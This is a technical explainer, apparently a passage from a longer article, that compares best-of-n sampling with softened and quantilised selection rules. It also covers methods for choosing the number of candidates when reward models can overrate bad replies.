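The simulated annotators in this experiment chose using the same formula that the scorer assumes. Real annotators may be less consistent about what they consider acceptable, which would make the zero point less reliable. A minimum score also does not filter out the most overrated replies, since their scores are high enough to pass any threshold that good replies can pass.

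## Is it better to select less strongly?

Selecting less strongly is better when the highest scores are unreliable, and worse when the scorer is accurate. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates. Other rules use the same scores and a large batch but don't always return the top-scoring candidate. In theory, some of these rules stop true quality from collapsing as the number of candidates, n, grows, but there is little evidence yet that they beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

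### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random and gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. If the scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it returns candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda s_j}}.$$

With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the candidates are chosen with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\lambda = 0$ all three are equally likely, which is no better than drawing a single reply. At $\lambda = 3$ the top candidate is chosen 95% of the time, and as $\lambda$ grows further the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

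*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from a trade-off between a high expected score and an even spread of probability over the candidates. The formula maximises the expected score plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of the choice, which measures how even that spread is.

Unlike best-of-n, the rule uses the gaps between scores. With $\lambda = 1$ and scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.44. That is sensible if a difference of 0.1 is mostly noise. But $\lambda$ has to suit the scorer's scale. If the same scorer's scores were 30, 20 and 10, the rule with $\lambda = 1$ would return the top candidate almost every time.

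Soft selection also gives little protection against a reply that the scorer overrates enormously. With scores of 13, 2 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the top candidate wins more than 99.99% of the time. Limiting the scores to a fixed range prevents this. For scores between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

times as likely as under the base model, and Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this number. As n grows, the number approaches $e^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$ that is about 20, so a fault that affects one reply in 1,000 can reach at most 2% of users however many candidates the system draws. Under best-of-1,000 the figure could be 63%.

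The usual way to limit the range of scores is to convert them to percentiles, but soft selection then does almost the same thing as drawing fewer candidates. With a very large batch and $\lambda = 17$, soft selection has a win rate of 94.1%, measured by the score itself, and a divergence of 1.83 nats. Best-of-16 gives nearly identical values with only 16 candidates. The case for soft selection is therefore stronger when the gaps between raw scores carry useful information. According to Aminian and colleagues, softening helps most when the scorer is poor.

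### A random number of candidates

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced in 2025, always returns the top-scoring candidate but draws a random number of them. The system takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-n. Averaging $n u^{n-1}$ over the possible values of n shows how much more likely a reply at percentile $u$ becomes:

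$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson is meant to imitate the exponentially tilted distribution that KL-penalised training aims for. When scores are percentiles, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. The same calculation for best-of-n gives a gap of at most about 0.023 nats, and no user would notice either gap.

Best-of-Poisson gives finer control because $\mu$ can take any value, including values that give selection strengths between best-of-2 and best-of-3. But some users get very little selection. With $\mu = 3$, the system draws four candidates on average, but only one about 5% of the time. Best-of-Poisson also doesn't prevent overoptimisation, since true quality can still fall as $\mu$ rises.

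### Picking at random from the top fraction

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, returns a random reply from the top fraction $q$ of the base model's replies. With 100 candidates and $q = 0.1$, the system picks one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

Its main attraction is a limit on expected harm that doesn't depend on the scorer. A reply in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other reply becomes impossible. If $h(y) \ge 0$ is the harm that a reply does, then

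$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilised}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h].$$

With $q = 0.1$, expected harm can't be more than ten times the base model's, even if the scorer gives its highest scores to the most harmful replies. A developer who trusts the base model's typical behaviour but not the scorer can rely on this limit. The limit is of little use if the base model is already dangerous.

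Best-of-n has a similar limit, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so best-of-10 and a random pick from the top 10% have the same worst case. The table compares the rules on the earlier example, in which true quality is standard normal and the noisy scorer's errors have the same spread. The quality columns leave out the fault, and the quantilisation rows assume a very large batch.

| Rule | True quality, exact scorer | True quality, noisy scorer | Chance of returning a one-in-1,000 fault that always scores highest |
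|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.0% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 9.5% |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 10% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 63% |

Quantilisation gets slightly better replies than best-of-n for the same worst case, because it never returns anything from outside the top fraction. Best-of-10 sometimes draws ten mediocre candidates and has to return one of them. But quantilisation needs far more than ten candidates to get the full benefit, so the small gain requires a lot of computation.

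### Preferring a typical candidate

Minimum Bayes risk, a rule used in machine translation, ignores the reward model and returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. If most candidates say that cooked rice keeps for a few days and one says a month, the rule returns one that says a few days.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use this average similarity to restrain best-of-n. Their system returns the candidate with the highest value of

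$$r(x,y_i) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. At $\beta = 0$ this is best-of-n, and for very large $\beta$ it is minimum Bayes risk. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 2.6 and an average similarity of 0.3, while another has a reward of 2.3 and a similarity of 0.7. Best-of-n returns the unusual candidate, but with $\beta = 1$ the totals are 2.9 and 3.0, so the more typical one wins.

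To measure similarity, Jinnai and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings' directions. They prove that the most similar candidate is the closest to the whole batch in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Under this distance, "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are nearly the same reply, whereas KL divergence treats them as entirely different. When they used a KL penalty instead, it did no better than best-of-n in most cases.

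In tests on AlpacaFarm and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the combined rule did better than both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk in a wide range of settings. The scorers were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger reward model used as the main judge on AlpacaFarm, and the combined rule would have less to correct with a better scorer.

The method can also fail when most of the batch is wrong. If eight out of ten candidates share a misconception, the similarity term favours it. The caution method of Yu, Wu and Block has the same weakness.

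### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-n is not just risky at large n but is the wrong rule, because it can fall short of the best achievable result even with the ideal n. They propose penalising $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence from the base model instead. With $\pi_0$ for the base model, this is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

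The $\chi^2$ divergence squares the relative change in a reply's probability, so it penalises large increases much more heavily than KL divergence does. Going from best-of-64 to best-of-1,000 raises the KL divergence from 3.2 to 5.9 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence from about 16 to 250.

Maximising the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence gives the rule

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - k}{\beta}\right),$$

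where $k$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Constrained pessimistic sampling later used the same weights behind a safety filter.) A reply's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, the cut-off is 1 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The $\chi^2$ rule differs much more from soft best-of-n when one reply scores far above the others. Suppose 99 candidates score 0 and one overrated candidate scores 5. Best-of-100 always returns the overrated one. Soft best-of-n with $\lambda = 1$ returns it 60% of the time, and the $\chi^2$ rule with $\beta = 1$ returns it 6% of the time.

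### Why coverage matters

Huang and colleagues compare each rule with a target distribution $\pi^*$ that writes good replies. How close a rule can get depends on the scorer's error and on coverage, which they measure with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the base model is right one time in ten, and the target keeps only the model's correct answers in their original proportions, then $C = 10$.

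Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root mean squared error on the base model's replies, with quality measured from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The $C/n$ term shrinks as $n$ grows because the system finds more good replies. The other term grows because best-of-n can make any reply $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error on the replies it returns can be $n$ times as large. The best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, and in some cases no $n$ can reduce the shortfall below order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

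With a suitable $\beta$ and enough candidates, the $\chi^2$ rule has a shortfall of about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and no rule can guarantee less. If $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-n. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee stays the same however large n becomes, so true quality can still fall, but not below the guaranteed level. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

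### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the two rules on school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, and competition maths (MATH). With the weak OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, while the $\chi^2$ rule kept its gains.

The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists the result for the $\chi^2$ rule first and the result for best-of-8,192 second.

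| Task | OASST | Gemma reward model | Llama reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9, −5.6 | 5.6, 4.1 | 12.0, 12.1 | 12.4, 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7, −5.6 | 14.3, 7.6 | 24.5, 25.4 | 21.1, 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4, 3.3 | 18.4, 15.4 | 41.5, 41.7 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The only clear difference is on GSM8K with OASST. The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other tasks, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the $\chi^2$ rule, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192, far beyond the best n for a weak scorer.

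Their theory predicts small differences on these tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, the target can make every correct answer more likely by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then also close to optimal. The differences grow only if the target makes some replies far more likely than others, as it might for essays or proofs of varying quality.

### Is best-of-n optimal after all?

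Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n looks suboptimal only because of how the earlier work measured success. (Block co-wrote both papers.) They judge a selection rule by how often its replies beat the base model's, instead of by the replies' average true quality. They also measure the scorer's error by how often it puts two random replies in the wrong order, which is closer to how developers train reward models. Unlike mean squared error, this measure doesn't change if every score is multiplied by ten.

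If the pairwise error is $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the shortfall in win rate under best-of-n is, apart from logarithms and constants, at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - n\right)\right].$$

The second term is the part of the target distribution that best-of-n can't reach, because best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely. If the target consists of the best 10% of replies, this term disappears once n reaches 10. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the right n. They also construct cases in which the $\chi^2$ rule, even with the best $\beta$, does worse than their own rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

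In Sriraman and Block's theory, best-of-n can still be overoptimised because $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ grows with $n$. Their remedy, which has the same form as quantilisation, is to draw $n$ candidates and return one at random from the top $1/M$ of them. This replaces $n$ with $M$ in the bound and adds a term of $1/n$, so drawing more candidates no longer weakens the guarantee. The developer still has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, but they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice for developers who don't need this protection.

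These guarantees are too weak to use for choosing n or $M$. A scorer that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.25, so at n = 4 the bound already allows a shortfall of 100%. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case. The theory also covers comparisons with a different model, such as GPT-4, but only if none of that model's replies are too rare under the base model. A much stronger model may not meet this condition, because it may write replies that the base model would almost never produce.

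### Why both results can hold

The two papers are consistent, because a rule can win nearly every comparison and still have a terrible average. Suppose a scorer ranks replies perfectly except for one disastrous reply in 1,000, which always gets the top score and has a quality of −100. The quality of the other replies follows a standard normal distribution.

| n | Win rate by true quality | Average true quality |
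|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.1 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.66 |
| 31 | 94% | −1.06 |

The win rate is highest at n = 31, but the average is highest at about n = 6. The win rate would be the same if the disastrous reply were worth −10 or −1,000, because that reply loses the comparison either way. A developer who chose n by win rate would return disastrous replies 3% of the time and get a worse average than the base model.

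Which result matters more therefore depends on the product. For a chatbot that suggests birthday messages, a bad reply does little harm, and win rate is a reasonable goal. For medical advice, the severity of the worst replies matters, so average quality is the better measure if the developer can put numbers on harm. When answers are only right or wrong, the two measures give the same result, and the papers agree that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

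### Adapting the rule to each prompt

Soft best-of-n selects hard enough to exploit a good scorer, and the $\chi^2$ rule is safer with a bad one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose moving between them according to the scores on each prompt. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a candidate with score $s$ has the weight

$$w(s) = \big[1 + (\alpha - 1)\lambda s\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

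As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear in the score. With $\lambda = 5$, a candidate that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, 12 times when $\alpha = 1.5$, and 6 times when $\alpha = 2$.

To choose $\alpha$, the system looks at the top $K$ scores, where $K$ is about $\sqrt{n}$, and calculates

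$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - s_{(K+1)}}{1 - s_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}.$$

Here $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ is a constant, such as the median $\hat\kappa$ across prompts. Hsu and colleagues call the tail "heavy" when $\hat\kappa$ is large, which in their model means that many replies score close to the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which have no maximum.

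The formula also makes selection more cautious when a single candidate scores far above the rest. If the top five of 16 scores are 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 and $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, then $\alpha$ is about 1.27 and selection is fairly strong. If the top score is instead 0.95 and the next four are all 0.30, $\alpha$ rises to 1.87 and selection becomes cautious. This helps if the top candidate is overrated, but hurts if it really is the best reply.

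Hsu and colleagues tested three small language models with four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost accuracy, while the straight-line rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and was more accurate than the straight-line rule. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with a reward model as the judge.

Part of this advantage may come from how they wrote the straight-line rule. Their version leaves out the cut-off $k$, so a reply that scores 1.0 can never have more than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, whereas Huang and colleagues' rule can drop the weaker reply altogether. The theoretical argument for adapting $\alpha$ is also indirect. It compares upper bounds on each rule's shortfall, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a rule performs better.

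The method suits large batches. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of $\hat\kappa$ can be very noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and with 16 candidates it is calculated from the top five scores. The method also requires a maximum score, which most reward models don't have, so the developer has to choose one.

### The price of caution

When the scorer is accurate, every rule that selects less strongly returns worse replies. If scores of 3, 2 and 1 are exactly right, soft best-of-n with $\lambda = 1$ returns replies worth 2.58 on average instead of 3. With an exact scorer, a random pick from the top 10% is worth 1.75 on average however many candidates the system draws, while best-of-1,000 reaches 3.24. Selecting less strongly can also make replies less safe, as it did when Skywork ranked the replies that had passed the safety filter.

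Selecting less strongly helps less when n is small. Best-of-16 can make a rare fault at most 16 times as common, so a rule that limits the increase to ten times changes little. Such a rule matters more for a system that draws hundreds or thousands of candidates, because the limit under best-of-n, a factor of n, is then too high to be useful.

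## How can a developer choose the number of candidates?

A developer cannot tell from the utility which number of candidates, n, is best, because the winner's average score rises with n whether or not the replies get better. Adding a 17th candidate to the first 16 never lowers the highest score, even if the scores are random. The developer therefore needs a second measure of quality that isn't used to select replies, such as human ratings, a test or a much stronger scorer, and a set of calibration prompts to apply it to.

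In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked answers to the GSM8K maths problems with OASST, the weak reward model that also led best-of-n to poor choices in earlier tests. The winners' scores kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For one of the three base models, Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest at n = 1.

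### The whole curve from one pool

A developer can use one pool of replies to compare different numbers of candidates, n, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, instead of drawing fresh batches for each. The system draws M replies to a prompt and scores them, and the developer uses the second measure to assess each reply's true quality. The developer then calculates the average true quality of the reply that best-of-n would select, taken over every possible batch of n replies from the pool.

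Number the replies from the highest score down. Reply $i$ wins a batch if the batch contains it and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $M-i$ replies below it. That is true of $\binom{M-i}{n-1}$ batches out of $\binom{M}{n}$, so with $q_i$ for the true quality of reply $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{M-n+1} \frac{\binom{M-i}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, q_i.$$

Suppose M = 4, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the true qualities in the same order are 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

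| n | Chance that each reply wins, from the top | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.50 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 3.33 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 0.30 |

The scorer ranked the worst reply highest, so the quality of the chosen reply falls as n grows, even though its score rises at every step. One prompt is very weak evidence, so a developer would average the curve over hundreds of prompts. If several replies have the same score, each gets the average quality of the tied group, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) explains in a study of image generators.

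The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, because every batch from the pool is a fair sample of n replies. Shortcuts can be biased. Suppose one answer in a pool of four is correct, and the developer wants the chance that two draws include a correct one. Plugging the observed rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^2$ gives 44%, but three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so the unbiased estimate is 50%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) includes a proof that the shortcut is too low on average.

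A pool of M replies contains no information about any n larger than M, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before n reaches M. The top reply's weight is $n/M$, so with 64 replies and n = 32, a single reply has half the weight in each prompt's estimate. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n under consideration.

*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that when a model judge gives the same reply a different score each time, reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate the winner's expected score. A developer with five judge scores per reply can select on four and evaluate with the fifth, or select on all five and have the judge score the winner once more. Either method removes the bias from random noise, but not the judge's systematic errors.

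### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the n at which true quality stops rising. It takes a set of replies that each have a score and a measured true quality, and converts the scores to percentiles $u$. If n could vary continuously, the slope of the quality curve would be

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$. HedgeTune finds the n that makes this zero and rounds it to a whole number.

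The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is positive above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 94th percentile at n = 16, and negative below it. Increasing n slightly shifts probability from replies below this percentile to replies above it, and the curve peaks when that shift no longer improves quality. In the toy case from the same paper, where quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, the condition becomes $n^2 = 156$, so HedgeTune would return 12.

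The same approach can set the strength $\lambda$ of soft best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 60,000 replies to one prompt, after altering the scores so that they were misleading only among the top 5%. From about n = 50, the true quality of the replies was about 10% higher with tuned soft best-of-n than with ordinary best-of-n.

HedgeTune needs the true quality of every calibration reply. A judge or reward model too expensive for live traffic could supply it, since calibration happens only once. The algorithm also relies on the curve having a single turning point, which isn't guaranteed, and a slope of zero can mark a low point as well as a peak. Computing the whole curve from the pool and looking at it seems a simpler way to choose n. Neither method by itself shows how far off the chosen n might be.

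### Using a log with one rating per prompt

Many products keep a log of single replies, each with a user rating or other outcome. Schweisthal and colleagues use such a log to estimate how well best-of-n would have done. For each logged prompt, they draw and score more replies to see where the logged reply ranks. If it is at percentile $u$, best-of-n would return it about $n u^{n-1}$ times as often as the base model does, so they give its outcome that weight in the average.

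Those weights are very uneven, so a few high-ranking replies dominate the average. To reduce the resulting noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts quality. Their estimate is the average over prompts of

$$\hat v_n + w_n\,(q - \hat q),$$

where $\hat v_n$ is the predicted quality of the winner, from the pool formula, $w_n$ is the logged reply's weight, and $q$ and $\hat q$ are its actual and predicted quality. If the predictions are wrong, the second term corrects them on average. If they are good, that term is small and adds little noise.

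Choosing the n with the highest estimate reintroduces the winner's curse, because an n can rank first through a lucky estimate. The paper proposes a safer rule. For each n, the developer calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single reply, with a margin wide enough to allow for the search over several values of n. The developer then picks the n with the highest bound, or uses n = 1 if no bound is above zero.

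In the GSM8K test, the researchers revealed whether one answer was correct for each of 3,973 problems and let the rules choose among nine values of n from 1 to 256. They repeated this 100 times and checked the choices on separate problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single answer. The brackets give the share of repetitions in which the chosen n lowered accuracy.

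| Scorer and base model | Always best-of-256 | Highest estimate | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 (0%) | +3.98 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 (0%) | +20.57 (0%) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 (0%) | +14.12 (0%) |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |

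The safer rule avoided most of the harm with the weak scorer but lost up to three points with the good one. It still chose a harmful n up to 14% of the time, although its bounds were set to allow 5%. The guarantee holds only as the log grows, and at n = 256 the uneven weights reduced 3,973 problems to the equivalent of about 25. At that n, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

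The correction term didn't help much in this test. In all six rows, choosing n from the predictions alone gave a better average result than choosing the n with the highest corrected estimate. The predictions were too high or too low by nearly the same amount at every n, so their errors didn't change which n looked best. The predictor was also trained on 3,500 further problems. In a simulation where the predictor overrated the same rare bad replies as the scorer, choosing by predictions alone did harm every time, while the corrected estimate led to a nearly optimal n. The correction is mainly useful for guarding against a predictor that shares the scorer's mistakes.

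### Testing the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues propose a quicker warning sign, which is whether the highest-scoring replies are any better than average. With $q(u)$ as before, $\bar q$ for the average quality of all replies and $\tau$ for the percentile where the top group starts, they calculate

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(q(u) - \bar q\big)\,du.$$

The developer measures $T_\tau$ on half of the prompts. A negative value means that a random reply is better than the replies the scorer rates highest. In that case, the developer chooses a cap on the number of candidates, n, and checks on the other half of the prompts whether the cap helps.

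They applied the test to public data with 32 replies per prompt, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task. Six of the 65 combinations of model and task had a negative value, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. With three others, including Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell from the start, so even a very large scorer can fail. On the six flagged combinations, capping n improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and a softened selection rule did almost as well.

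The test predicted very well where a cap would help. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, the test ranked them correctly 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy was correct 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither figure is precise, because a cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-samples. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores, without quality labels, was correct 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

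Adding candidates can lower quality even when the value is positive. If the four qualities in the earlier example were 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the top-scored reply (0.7) would be better than the average of 0.575, but expected quality would fall from 0.75 with best-of-3 to 0.70 with best-of-4. The test also can't show what happens with pools larger than the one tested.

The developer has to calibrate with the scorer exactly as the product will use it. When Gui, Shao and colleagues gave a reward model called Tulu the answers to competition maths problems without the questions, the best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by six points between n = 4 and n = 256. When they replaced the question with a placeholder, which kept the input's usual layout, accuracy showed no clear fall. The changed layout may therefore have caused much of the earlier fall.

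### Do reward-model benchmarks predict success?

Benchmarks can help a developer choose which scorers to try, but not which n to use. In the largest comparison, *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by asking them to pick the one correct reply out of four. It then used each model for best-of-16 on seven other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. Factuality scores were the best guide, and maths scores predicted results in maths and coding especially well. Benchmark scores were less predictive for following precise instructions and recalling obscure facts.

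A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and it was measured across reward models that range from poor to excellent. Among the top ten, the order could be much less informative. All the replies came from one base model, Tulu 3 8B, and all the results are for n = 16. The benchmark also predicted reinforcement learning results poorly. A top-scoring reward model often failed to help if it was built from a different base model than the one being trained.

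Other studies broadly agree when the task resembles the benchmark. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores had larger best-of-n gains in code and maths. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), three ways of training a reward model ranked in the same order on pairwise accuracy and best-of-4, even on a dataset not used in training.

More candidates may not help when replies must suit one person's taste. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested general reward models on short texts in a particular person's style. Going from n = 1 to n = 64 brought almost no improvement and sometimes made the match with the reference text worse. One of the scorers that made it worse came from Skywork's second series, which also has the top entry on *RewardBench 2*. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with best-of-n results of only 0.09 for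 two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences and 0.26 for its own, apparently from just six reward models.

A judge whose scores correlate well with reference scores overall can still choose poorly among the replies to each prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the dataset but achieved only 21% of the possible gain from selection. A developer can calculate that percentage from the calibration pool by comparing the reply the judge picks with a random reply and with the best one available.

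### A curve for each objective

With several objectives, the developer needs a separate quality curve for each, because the total can rise while one objective falls. For example, four replies in a pool, ranked from highest to lowest utility, might have a true helpfulness of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and a true safety of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85.

| n | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
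| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A developer who tracked only the average would choose n = 4 and not notice that safety had dropped by a tenth of a point, even though the measurements are perfect. With both curves, the developer can set a minimum for safety, say 0.75, and choose the largest n that meets it, which is 2.

The pool formula uses the same weights for every curve, and only the labels change. For safety, labeling each reply as acceptable or unacceptable helps because the curve then shows how often users would get an unacceptable reply, which an average can hide. Measuring rare failures takes many prompts. Even if none of 300 winners is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

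The same reasoning applies to different kinds of prompt. Gui, Shao and colleagues found every flagged failure in one of five tasks, and an average over all five could have hidden them. A developer who checks more curves needs wider margins, because each curve adds another chance of a random dip or rise.

Changing the weights in the utility changes the ranking and therefore every curve. If the whole pool is already labeled, the developer can re-sort the same replies and recompute the curves in seconds, without new labels. But if developers try many settings, some will look good on those prompts by luck, so they need to check the final weights and n on prompts they didn't use for tuning.
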